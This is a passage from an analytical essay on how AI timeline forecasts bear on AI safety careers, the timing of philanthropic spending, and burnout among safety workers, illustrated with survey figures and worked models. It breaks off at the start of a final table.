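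Most of the other outcome data come from the programmes themselves. In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS found that 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, which does not mean they were hired. The unsigned analysis *Where do MATS alumni go?* uses a 2025 survey with 123 respondents and warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. MATS says about 80% of its alumni stay in AI safety, but that figure can include people on a series of temporary grants. When it followed up 18 fellows five months after an extension of the programme, six were doing independent research, four were in doctoral programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. Eighteen people are too few to give a reliable rate, though MATS partly blamed the unemployment on a shortage of safety jobs.

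In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that much of the shortage was of experienced staff who could supervise and train juniors. Organisations therefore looked for people who could work almost alone from the start. They relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues, which helps explain why fellowships matter so much. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that nearly all entry programmes train researchers even though other roles are more neglected. Todd's claim that people can enter the field within months is more believable for an experienced operations manager than for a new graduate who wants to do research.

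The shortage of supervision makes a doctorate look somewhat better, because a university can provide years of it. The doctorate example also assumed the job was available immediately. If the graduate would spend a year looking for one, the doctorate would need to multiply their usefulness by 1.9 under the early forecast, rather than 2.3, so a doctorate that doubles their usefulness becomes slightly better than the job. But a student whose supervisor is unknown in AI safety could finish with a good degree and still lack the recommendation employers want.

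None of these figures measure how many people changed their plans because of timelines. The growth from 400 workers to 1,100 could also reflect more funding, the publicity that followed ChatGPT or a more complete count. 80,000 Hours has collected information on people's careers in AI risk since 2024, but it doesn't seem to have published how many have stable jobs. To measure the effect of a forecast, somebody would have to record people's plans before the forecast changed, ask the same people again a year or two later, and find out what else had changed for those with new plans.

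## Money: spending now or later

Most jobs that new fellows hope for depend on grants, so the field's growth depends partly on when funders spend money. Unlike someone starting a career, a donor can wait a year and have more to give, because invested money grows. The donor may also learn which projects work. But if transformative AI arrives before the donor gives, money saved to prepare for it may be useless for that purpose.

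Suppose a donor earns a return of r a year, and h is the chance that transformative AI arrives during the year. If money does no good afterwards, saving a dollar for a year is better than spending it now when

(1 + r) × (1 − h) > 1

The table applies this to the five-year forecasts from the example of Ord's book, assuming the chance is the same every year. The last column is for a donor who expects each dollar to do 10% less good next year, because other donors will have paid for the best projects by then.

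| Chance of AI within five years | Chance per year | Return needed to justify waiting | Return needed if a dollar also does 10% less good each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord) | 4.4% | 4.6% | 16% |
| 50% | 12.9% | 15% | 28% |
| 63% | 18.0% | 22% | 36% |
| 80% | 27.5% | 38% | 53% |

At an ordinary return of 5%, spending now and waiting are almost equally good on Ord's forecast, and spending now is clearly better on the others. Learning, unlike crowding, lowers the return needed to justify waiting. If a year of learning made each dollar 10% more useful, a donor who thinks AI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years would need a return of only about 4%.

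### The case for patience

The economist Philip Trammell is the best-known defender of "patient philanthropy", which means investing money and giving it away much later, perhaps after a century or more. His argument doesn't require everyone to save, because the choice between spending and saving depends on investment returns, the cost of doing good and the discount rate (how much less a funder values later benefits). *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) allows all three to change over time.

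Saving money to spend later looks very attractive when the yearly risk is small. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance each year of making the money useless, a fund earning 5% a year will grow to about 48 times its starting value in expectation after a century. If the risk is instead transformative AI, with a 50% chance of arriving in each five-year period, the fund's expected value falls to about 41% of its starting value after ten years.

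When a donor should spend also depends on other donors' plans. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) studies funders who care about the same project but differ in how patient they are. In the simplest cases, the impatient funders do all the early spending and leave the later spending to the patient ones. This suggests that AI safety funders could divide their spending in a similar way, because a high chance that money will soon become useless affects a funder much as impatience does. If people who expect AI in 2028 are already spending heavily, someone who expects it in 2045 has more reason to save.

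Some objections to giving later have nothing to do with AI. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagined giving $10 billion to poor people, who could then invest it themselves at 7% a year. A donor who instead keeps the money and invests it on their behalf needs a reason to think the recipients would be wrong to spend it now. This is a good objection for donors who want to help particular people, but it's weaker for AI safety, where the money mostly pays for research and policy work.

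### A model from 2022

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, did the calculation in much more detail. Their model has one funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and decides each year how much to spend on research and how much on influence over AI developers. The funder wants to maximize the chance that AGI goes well. The model calculates this by multiplying the chance that AGI arrives in each year by the chance of success given the preparations made by then, and adding up the results.

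The main inputs were Cook's own estimates:

- The funder starts with $4 billion. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first, slowing towards 8.5% over about ten years.
- A discount of 2% a year covers other catastrophes and anything else that would make the work useless.
- Doubling a year's spending on research produces only 23% more new research, and doubling spending on influence produces 15% more new influence.
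- Influence fades quickly, losing half its value in about 2.8 years. It also gets more expensive as competition grows.
- If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% if safety is easy, 10% if it's moderately difficult and 4% if it's hard.

They then calculated the best spending plan for three forecasts. The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030. It gives a range where the paper's text has slightly different figures in different places.

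| Difficulty of safety | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

At the time, funders were spending at most about 3% a year. Spending faster than the money grows can make sense because spending more in a single year brings diminishing returns. A funder who saves everything to spend in one year gets much less research than one who spreads the spending out. But when safety is hard and AGI is far away, a little early spending hardly changes the chance of success, so it's better to save until there is enough money to raise that chance significantly.

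With a median AGI date of 2030 and medium difficulty, the best plan scored 39% higher than spending a constant 4% a year. With a 2050 median and high difficulty, the best plan scored less than 2% higher. Getting the timing right therefore mattered most for people who expected AGI soon.

The high rates also depend on being fairly sure of the inputs. Cook later ran the model with uncertainty about nearly all of them and found that the best constant rate was only 4 to 6% a year. If the funder could change the rate once, in 2030, the best rates were about 8% before then and 6% afterwards. These results still support spending more than 3%, but far less than 35%. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, and about some for only that long.

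In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) also estimated how much a funder gains by changing its plan when its forecast changes. A funder that went from being nearly certain of a medium timeline to being nearly certain of a short one gained 40% by switching to the new best plan. A funder whose forecast changed in the other direction gained 20% by switching. By these estimates, a funder loses more by failing to notice that AI is close than by making the opposite mistake.

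### What has changed since

The starting sum was out of date within weeks. Cook based it on a 15% share for AI safety of the $32.3 billion of wealth in effective altruism, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the same share would have been worth about $2.3 billion. The rise of AI companies has since created a great deal of new wealth, which the model couldn't represent well either, because it assumes that money grows smoothly and that new donors never arrive all at once.

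Forecasts have moved even further from the model's assumptions. Cook quoted a Metaculus median of 2040, which had moved to November 2030 by mid-2026. That is close to the model's shortest forecast, but a median of 2030 left about eight years to spend the money in 2022 and leaves about four now. Someone who agrees with Lifland and colleagues has even less time. The right rate for people with forecasts this short is therefore probably above the 25 to 35% in the first column of the table, if they can find good ways to spend the money.

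The model also assumed that spending couldn't delay AGI and that AI didn't help with safety research. Both assumptions are harder to defend now that donors pay for campaigns to slow AI down and companies use AI for much of their research. Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest omission, especially for long timelines, was research paid for by other people.

In some versions of the model, the funder hears a "fire alarm" shortly before AGI and can then spend part of the remaining money very quickly. As of late 2026, METR's report on Anthropic is perhaps the nearest thing to such an alarm, though the alarm in the model gives the exact date of AGI. Cook later admitted that Trammell had found a subtle problem in how the model handled the period after the alarm, and said he hadn't calculated corrected results. He guessed that money probably won't be useful after AGI, so donors should give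 faster.

Individual donors may prefer a simpler rule. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) considers how quickly to give away money he earned at a technology company. If he knew AI would transform the world in five years, he would give 20% of the original sum each year, and if he knew it would take ten, he would give 10%. If both are equally likely, he applies each plan to half the money, giving 15% a year for five years, then 5% a year for the next five if AI has not yet transformed the world. With a range of dates around a median of seven years, he would give about 20% in the first year and less each year after that.

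### How Coefficient Giving sped up

The field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has greatly increased its spending. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on course to commit over $1 billion that year, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

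It now gives bigger grants. It made most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks in 2026. The largest AI safety grant was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research was to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three.

Grant decisions have also become faster. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* promised applicants a decision within roughly two months. By September 2026, a typical grant needed approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The funder took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. That was presumably one of its fastest decisions, since it chose the example to illustrate its speed.

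In 2025 Claire Zabel, one of the funder's longest-serving grantmakers, started a team to work out what the funder should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. Its other AI teams specialise by subject and hedge across different possible arrival dates.

The speed of the change seems to have surprised even Coefficient Giving's leaders. In March, Alexander Berger, the chief executive, warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. His staff had limited time, and he thought some of them would do more good by helping create organisations that could use large sums in 2027 and 2028. He also admitted that people with short timelines had predicted AI progress much better than he had.

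### Two reasons for the same increase

Coefficient Giving gave two reasons for spending more. One was shorter timelines. The other was that it expected many new donors and wanted organisations to be large and capable enough to use their money well. Even someone who expects AI in 2045 could want to prepare for those donors.

Global health funding offers a rough comparison with AI safety funding, because short AI timelines are a much weaker reason to hurry in global health. Coefficient Giving first set aside $175 million in 2026 for programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looks for cost-effective ways to help the world's poorest people. It later raised this to $1 billion, nearly six times as much, while AI safety commitments roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) calls the global health increase a temporary surge, mainly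 to prepare for new donors.

So the funder was willing to expand very quickly for reasons other than AI timelines, though it might not have tripled its AI grants if it hadn't expected short timelines. The comparison is also imperfect because cuts to government aid had left more good global health projects without money. Zabel's team is the clearest effect of the forecast, since there would be little reason to create the team without it.

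Other causes therefore gained money during the rush towards AI, at least from this funder. It also increased its giving to farm animal welfare. In August it made its largest grant ever to the Against Malaria Foundation, for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In October, the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that the charity would also benefit from some of the funder's investments. fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026) describes another $10 million to $30 million for health and economic projects that take account of AI's possible effects.

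It is less certain that the gains will last, since Coefficient Giving says the global health surge is temporary. Pandemic projects unrelated to AI also lost an obvious source of funding when EA Funds closed its Long-Term Future Fund.

Funders of other causes disagree about how much to change. *Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more* compares the problem to the 2024 American election, when Donald Trump had a roughly even chance of winning, but many global health and climate funders hadn't prepared for it and were surprised by his government's cuts. One reader found it odd that someone could become convinced of short timelines, adjust their grants a little and never consider moving to AI. In a 2025 discussion, *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, another person thought a funder who responded to short timelines by spending everything on quick improvements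 in welfare and nothing on preparing for AI would be almost a parody.

### Too few people to give the money away

Coefficient Giving says its main limit is now staff time. In spring 2026, its AI teams expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. When they hired one fewer person, the money that person would have directed usually went unspent for another year. They had extended a deadline because too few people applied, and they often filled fewer posts than planned.

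One forum user found this hard to believe. He said he could immediately name five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million, so he didn't see why the funder needed a long investigation. A grantmaker replied that some organisations wanted to depend less on one funder, some could spend more but less effectively than other grantees, and some were waiting for a review. The funder's staff also spent much of their time looking for people to found new organisations, which takes far longer than answering applications.

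These answers are plausible, but they imply that part of the shortage comes from how the funder chooses to work. If AI is 18 months away, a quick grant to a decent existing organisation may be worth more than funding an excellent new one that opens next year. If it's five years away, the new organisation is probably the better choice.

Faster vetting lets the same staff make more grants, but they will make more mistakes. Suppose careful grantmakers approve 100 projects and 80 succeed, while faster ones approve 200 and 130 succeed. The faster method produces 50 more successes and 50 more failures. If failures only waste money that would otherwise sit unused, this is a good trade. It is a bad trade if the average failure does more harm than a success does good. That could happen in AI safety, where a grant might speed up a dangerous technology or discredit a good policy. One critic thought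 Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI looked fairly terrible in hindsight.

Lightcone Commons, a new platform from the organisation that runs LessWrong, is meant to spread the work of vetting. Donors can rely on shared evaluators with good track records and split the cost of projects without committing money in advance. This should help donors who have no staff, though if they all trust the same few evaluators, one bad judgement could affect many of them.

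Even a well-chosen organisation can't always use money quickly. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that extra money in 2028 may come too late, because training people and earning officials' trust take time. Coefficient Giving also thinks money that organisations receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years. Both arguments favour spending early even if good projects are scarce, as long as the spending makes organisations better at using later money.

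Other funders have also hurried. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. The foundation promised final decisions within eight weeks and told applicants that time was running out.

### Saving for the intelligence explosion

The new donors have the strongest reasons to consider waiting, because so much of their wealth is in AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported Berger's projection that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic had done so by late November.

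MacAskill and Tom Davidson argued for waiting in Forethought's 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They thought donors who take transformative AI seriously might multiply their money 10 to 100 times by investing it. They also rejected the idea that donors must spend their money before AGI, since most of it might do more good during the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself and donors could hire AI workers. This goes further than MacAskill's earlier suggestion that later scenarios may suit funders.

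They mentioned several problems with the plan. New money might crowd out their own, donors' values might change while they wait, and AI might not be able to speed up lessons that people can only learn from experience. They thought the case for waiting was much weaker for small donors.

MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give away about 5% of their money before the end of 2029. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, argued for 30 to 50%. For someone with $10 billion, that means giving $3 billion to $5 billion instead of $500 million. Carol N's main point was that future donors already own AI shares. Someone who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of the field's funding. If they wait until it becomes $10 billion, the other donors' money will also have grown tenfold, and the $10 billion might be only 1% of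 a trillion dollars in yearly funding.

The comparison assumes that a donor's impact depends on their share of total funding, which is too simple if AI creates many more useful things to buy. But it shows why a tenfold return needn't mean ten times the impact.

The return is also uncertain. OscarD, who replied to Dickens's post, thought funds that bet on AI could reasonably expect to earn 50 to 100% a year. Dickens, who normally assumes 5% above inflation, pointed out that investors can already see how well AI shares have done, and that shares which rise unusually fast for three to five years have tended to do worse afterwards.

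A high average return can also be misleading if the gains come too late to spend. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI transforms the world within three years and a donor's AI shares rise tenfold. Otherwise, progress stalls and the shares lose 80% of their value. On average, each dollar becomes $5.10. But if money is useless after AI transforms the world, only the second outcome counts. Each dollar saved then gives the donor a 50% chance of having 20 useful cents, which is worth 10 cents on average.

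Waiting therefore makes sense for this donor only if money stays useful during or after the explosion. Mowshowitz thinks it mostly won't, because by then people will either have lost control or be doing well and have plenty of money, and in both cases the best opportunities to help will have passed. Carol N suggested that MacAskill disagrees because he thinks futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are, so improving them matters more to him than preventing extinction. Someone who mainly wants to prevent a takeover has much less reason to wait, because the defences have to be ready before the dangerous systems are.

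People have had a similar argument about the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns part of OpenAI. *$1 billion is not enough* calls for it to spend faster. One reader thought the charities it supports might prefer $10,000 in six years to $100 today, but the foundation's OpenAI shares would have to grow by about 115% a year to make that possible. Another critic said an organisation that expects AGI very soon shouldn't move slowly, but someone else pointed out that most of the foundation's board members haven't said what they expect.

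Spending now doesn't remove the risk of depending on AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person replied with an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but thought the true figure might be higher. If that happened, many of the field's biggest funders would lose money too. Another person thought this might not matter much, since funding would be less urgent if AI had slowed down. That's true of emergency projects, but slow research and new organisations would then become more valuable, just as their funding disappeared. A donor who wants to support them could sell some AI shares now and keep the money in something safer.

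Another danger is that money from AI companies will affect which projects get support. In a discussion of *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, one person wondered whether grantmakers might avoid recommending campaigns for a pause because some of their clients have close ties to the AI industry. They also worried that the public could come to see charities with such donors as a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders. A donor who gives quickly can fund a pause campaign before the decisions it is meant to influence, but may be paying with shares that would lose value if the campaign succeeded.

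## Strain and burnout

More money lets organisations hire faster, but many people already in the field are struggling. In 2026 Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org, surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and other causes that effective altruists favour. He described the results on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an interview recorded that June. The podcast's host, Rodriguez (2026), puts the number of respondents at about 80, though between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

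Respondents picked their psychological difficulties from a list, and the median person picked six. The most common was trouble switching off from work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome, a secret fear of not being good enough for the job (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%), and anxiety or worry (54%). Hopelessness or depression was reported by 29%. About half said their difficulties made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

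These figures may be too high, because people with problems were probably more likely to answer, or too low, because people who had already burned out and left were probably less likely to. Even a random sample of 80 would leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. "Burnout" is also a loose term, and Greenberg said it could mean anything from losing motivation to being too stressed to function.

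Greenberg doesn't mention his team asking anyone when they expected transformative AI. He also gave no separate figures for people in animal welfare, who mostly aren't working to a deadline set by AI. The survey therefore shows that many people find this kind of work hard, but not whether the work is harder for people who expect transformative AI in 2028 than for those who expect it in 2045.

In September 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that several employees of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests the most advanced models for the government, had taken leave or received professional counselling because of mental difficulties. According to the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times (2026), which retold the story, four people familiar with the matter attributed these difficulties to the intense testing before each new model came out and to watching AI spread faster than the staff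 had expected while its abilities rose sharply.

Only the second of these has much to do with timelines. Accountants and game developers also work very hard before fixed dates, and their work has nothing to do with existential risk. The story mentions "several" employees but gives no rate, so it doesn't show whether the institute loses more staff time to stress than other government bodies do. Still, these people saw what new models could do before almost anyone else, so if fast progress frightens people, they would be among the first affected.

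### Five possible causes

Far fewer people in Greenberg's survey reported fear of death than trouble switching off, even though fear of what AI will do is the most obvious explanation for the strain. In the survey, 22% chose fear of death, for themselves or for others, and about 9% raised it when asked to describe their difficulties in their own words.

Short timelines could make the fear of catastrophe harder to live with. Greenberg thinks fear prepares people for drastic action, which is useful briefly but unhealthy when it lasts for months. He sees constant news-checking as part of the problem, and compares it to the habit of a friend who is terrified of flying. The friend flies regularly, but he studies the weather first and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he never learns that flying is safe, only that it's safe if he checks obsessively. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time,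 people who read a stressful article don't learn about any new danger.

That guess may be a bit high for people in AI safety. METR's report in November moved several forecasts by a year or more, and a person planning their next job had good reason to read it. But someone who read one good AI newsletter a week would have heard about it within days. (Fear can also make people more willing to believe in an early date, as Valentine suggested, so a link between the two wouldn't show which came first.)

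*Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that burnout in AI safety usually comes from losing hope, because people are working on something that probably won't succeed and failure means death. The author knows many people who took weeks or months off and had exactly the same problem when they returned, because overwork hadn't caused it.

The post suggests two ways to check whether hopelessness has a cause other than AI. Hopelessness is probably a symptom of depression if it extends to most of a person's plans, including ones unrelated to AI. Someone who has thought for years that AI safety had poor odds, but felt fine for most of that time, should also look for another cause.

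Lost hope probably doesn't explain most of the burnout in Greenberg's figures. Since 59% reported burnout and only 29% reported hopelessness or depression, at least half of the people with burnout didn't report feeling hopeless. Some may have thought their chances were poor without calling it hopelessness. People can also lose hope when the forecast date isn't near. MIRI's leaders decided that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time when their researchers' median forecast was still nine years away.

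Other people can't rest because so much seems to depend on their work. One respondent wrote that the feeling of having done enough for the day "almost never arrives". A senior programme manager who had worked with people across AI safety thought this could explain why burnout was high even among those who didn't work the longest hours. They might leave the office at six but spend the evening wondering whether they should have stayed.

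A deadline probably adds to this guilt, because a weekend off in 2027 may seem impossible to make up for later. But people who work to end factory farming can feel the same guilt without a deadline. The guilt can also be about more than the work. When Rodriguez examined why she found rest difficult, she noticed that she also wanted people to admire her for working hard and liked to think she might be one of the few who could make a difference.

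It's also hard to stop thinking about AI when everyone nearby is talking about it. One forum writer spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, an office in the San Francisco Bay Area shared by people from many AI safety organisations. Residents could discuss AI over lunch, go home to housemates who worked on AI, then meet the same people at an event. One resident had arrived almost sure they would rearrange their life to work in the field. They burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career, and the writer didn't think workload alone explained it. Greenberg, who lives in New York, was shocked on visits to the Bay Area that people talked about AI even at parties.

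Having no such colleagues can be as hard as having them. In the survey, 32% reported loneliness or isolation, and 28% reported work-related relationship difficulties. A forum user outside the Bay Area found it maddening to think about AI safety with so little support or understanding from the people around them.

Finally, some causes of strain have nothing to do with AI. Many newcomers go from one short fellowship or grant to the next, as the figures on alumni suggest. They are often young and have never had to work out how hard they can push themselves. Several people at Constellation that summer were surprised by unclear instructions and poor communication from senior colleagues, who could be excellent in an emergency but were less reliable day to day.

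### Early-career academics

Bene, a forum user from outside AI safety, thought ordinary causes like these deserved more attention. Bene argued that people in the field may prefer to blame their suffering on the importance of their work, because this is more flattering than blaming long hours, insecure careers and colleagues who compete for status. Bene used GPT to find similar figures for PhD students and postdocs, who work under many of the same conditions.

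| Difficulty | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% | 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns | 6,320 PhD students, *Nature*, 2019 |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts | 302 Australian PhD students |
| Anxiety | 54% | 39% had symptoms of an anxiety disorder | 7,600 postdocs, *Nature* |
| Anxiety | 54% | 17% had clinically significant symptoms | 15,626 PhD students in nine studies |
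| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 26.5% had symptoms of a depressive disorder | 7,600 postdocs, *Nature* |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely | 222 doctoral researchers around Berlin, during the pandemic |
| Thinking of leaving | 45% | 51% had considered leaving because of their mental health | 7,600 postdocs, *Nature* |

Few of these similar-looking numbers measure the same thing. Ranking work–life balance among one's main concerns is different from being unable to switch off. Greenberg's respondents could choose "anxiety or worry" after a few bad weeks, while the academic studies looked for symptoms of a disorder. His 45% includes people who considered only cutting back.

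Clinical disorders may be the fairest basis for comparison. Greenberg found very few, whereas the studies of academics found symptoms of anxiety or depression in 17 to 39% of people. This suggests that academics are worse off, but Greenberg gave no exact figure, and different questionnaires can produce very different rates.

One reply to Bene contrasted AI safety with academia, which is notorious for low pay, too many PhDs for the available posts and little job security. AI safety has plenty of money and, the reply claimed, lacks those problems. If people in AI safety are just as anxious and lonely, the reply argued, something else must be hurting them, probably the constant thought of catastrophe. The same person doubted that anyone could learn much about mental health from universities, which had known about their own crisis for decades without solving it.

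Bene answered that much of the AI safety workforce doesn't have secure jobs. One of the directors of MATS, for example, said that 63% of its past fellows had gone straight from the fellowship to applying for money to work independently. Some fellowships pay well but may last only ten weeks, while a postdoc typically knows where their salary will come from for a year or more. Bene therefore saw no reason to treat similar rates of distress as a sign that existential risk was an unusual burden.

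This is a good answer to the reply, but similar rates don't show that the causes are the same. A postdoc may be anxious about finding a permanent post and a safety researcher about human extinction, and both would give the same answer on a survey. Comparing people within AI safety would help. If researchers with permanent, well-paid jobs are as burned out as those on ten-week fellowships, insecure employment can't be the main cause.

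The academic comparison also matters for what employers should do. If insecure work is a large part of the problem, funders could help hundreds of people at once, which therapy can't do, by offering two-year grants instead of three-month ones.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Positive effects of EA on mental health* also denies that this kind of work is unusual in carrying risks, and compares it with the work of dentists, librarians and restaurant workers, among others. The centre thinks effective altruism seems to be good for many people's mental health. It supports the movement and so has an interest in saying this, but some of Greenberg's respondents agreed. A couple complained that he hadn't let them answer that the work had made them feel better. Others said their anxiety fell once they started doing something about the danger, even something small.

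### What therapists see

Before the interview, Rodriguez talked to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They described problems that often change over time. Some people feel a kind of high when they first become convinced of the danger, because they've learned something important and have a chance to act on it. Then they can settle into a constant, low-level state of emergency, compulsively checking the news and feeling unable to slow down. After longer in the field, some alternate between working frantically and crashing. Others decide the problem is harder than they thought and that nothing they do will matter.

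The therapists also told Rodriguez that some patients could no longer relate to close friends who disagreed with them about when superintelligence would come, or about whether it was acceptable to work at a company like OpenAI. With so much at stake, a friend they believe is wrong can seem to be helping to cause the catastrophe.

Another psychotherapist, Ivanov, in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, describes six typical patients, with the details changed to protect real ones:

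- Alex, an engineer, quits a company that works on ageing because he expects AI either to cure ageing or to kill everyone. He even wonders whether to floss his teeth.
- Bella can't tell whether she has one year left or five, and becomes more anxious when her therapist treats the fear as irrational.
- Chang has made AI safety his whole identity, down to a paperclip tattoo, and feels that his family doesn't understand.
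- Dmitry, a student, thinks about nothing else until he burns out, then gets depressed because he can't work.
- Ezra is intimidated by how talented everyone seems. Every organisation he applies to rejects him, and he takes a job outside the field.
- Francesca finds the arguments for the danger convincing but begins to doubt them because respected scientists think people who worry about it are weird.

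Ivanov considers these patterns highly specific to AI safety. That seems right for Alex and Bella, the only two whose troubles clearly depend on when AI arrives. But a young actor could easily have Ezra's problem, and many ambitious students end up like Dmitry. Bella suffers more from not knowing the date than from its being close. If she is typical, a wide forecast like Ord's could be better for planning but worse for peace of mind.

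Therapists see only the people who ask for help, so neither account shows how common these problems are. Many people who might benefit don't ask. One coach who had been involved in effective altruism for a decade had received perhaps a dozen enquiries from the movement outside its conferences, and took on fewer than half. A directory for the movement lists 80 therapists and coaches, so a general shortage doesn't seem to be the reason.

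Some people may expect an outsider not to understand. Greenberg thinks that listing the evidence for and against a worry, a common exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy, is unhelpful for someone who has already studied the evidence and found it alarming. Researchers may also worry that talking to a therapist would break a confidentiality agreement with their employer. When one forum user raised this, another asked whether any company actually stopped its staff from doing so. *Knowing too much alone* suggests that further general messages about mental health are unlikely to help, because people have tried them many times. Its author knew of no study of distress among AI safety workers specifically and was reasoning mostly by analogy.

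Counting only those who had tried each remedy, respondents most often described therapy, medication and talking to friends or family as helpful. With friends who don't share the worry about AI, Greenberg suggests talking about how the work feels rather than arguing over whether the danger is real. A parent who thinks AI will be fine can still sympathise with a son who hasn't slept properly for a month.

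### Sprinting or keeping a steady pace

If the time left is short, some people will accept the strain to get more done. One forum writer asked an AI model how much work the AI safety field loses to poor mental health. Its rough estimate was 6 to 7%, with an 80% interval from 3 to 13%. A commenter objected that the belief that the stakes are enormous makes people anxious but also leads them to change careers and work hard, so a calmer field might be less productive.

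Greenberg thinks this is mostly backwards. He compares people who never rest to a runner who tries to win a race by running at top speed throughout. He accepts that guilt and self-criticism often make people work harder, but says they can also burn people out. His formula for productivity multiplies hours worked by the amount done per hour and by the importance of the work. Adding hours is the obvious way to raise the total, but he thinks it is often the worst way for people who already work hard.

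Suppose someone working at a steady pace does 1 unit of good a month. If they sprint, they do 1.5 units a month for six months, then burn out and do 0.25 units a month for the next six. The table shows what they would achieve before AI makes human work irrelevant. All the numbers are invented, because neither Greenberg nor the therapists measured how much people get done in a sprint or how long they take to recover.

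| Time until the deadline | Steady pace | One sprint, then a steady pace after recovery | A sprint every year | One sprint, then leaving the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 months | 9 | 9.75 | 9.75 | 9 |
| 12 months | 12 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 9 |
| 24 months | 24 | 22.5 | 21 | 9 |
| 36 months | 36 | 34.5 | 31.5 | 9 |

After six months the sprinter is 3 units ahead. Burnout then shrinks the lead by 0.75 units a month, so it is gone after another four months. A sprint that ends in burnout is therefore better only if the deadline is less than ten months away. If the sprinter works 50% more hours but gets a sixth less done in each, they produce 1.25 units a month, and the limit falls to eight months.

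Nobody knows the deadline. If it falls within a year, with every date equally likely, the sprint gains about 1.1 units on average, but if it falls later, the sprint loses 1.5. Someone who is sure to burn out should therefore sprint only if they think the chance of a deadline within a year is above about 57%. Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is too low to justify the sprint. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues, 35 to 65% before 2028, might be high enough near the top of its range.

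But burnout isn't certain, and this matters more than the exact date. A sprinter who avoids burnout and then returns to a steady pace stays 3 units ahead for good. If people recover as quickly as the example assumes, one sprint is worth trying over any period longer than a year when the chance of burnout is below two in three. If burning out means leaving permanently and the deadline is three years away, the chance has to be below one in ten. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* gives some reason to expect slow recoveries, since time off doesn't help people whose real problem is something else.

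The calculation also weights every month equally. If work in the first six months counts for more than 1.5 times as much as later work, one sprint is better whatever the deadline, even if it ends in burnout. Early work could matter that much for an engineer who has to finish a safety test before a company releases a model. This is less likely for someone in policy, who can't predict when an opening will come. A person who sprints and crashes every year spends half their time burned out, so they have an even chance of being unable to help when a minister calls. Exhausted people may also misjudge which work matters, and Rodriguez lists judgement among the things that constant fear damages.

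These calculations support a position between Greenberg's advice and Shlegeris's defence of 60-hour weeks. A short period of intense work with a clear purpose can make sense even for someone who expects AI in 2040. Keeping up that intensity until AI arrives makes sense for very few people, because even those with the earliest forecasts could easily have two or three years left. One respondent described something close to the worst of both approaches, swinging between frantic work and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating".

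The calculations leave out the harm to the person, which matters whether or not it reduces their output. They also leave out what frightened people might do. After a serious AI incident, a LessWrong writer noticed that a few people had begun to say they were "in the endgame", and worried that as this mood spread, someone without support would do something desperate that set back the whole effort.

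### Isolating the effect of the forecast

Each explanation for the strain predicts something different, so researchers could test them against one another.

| Possible cause | What researchers should find if it matters |
|---|---|
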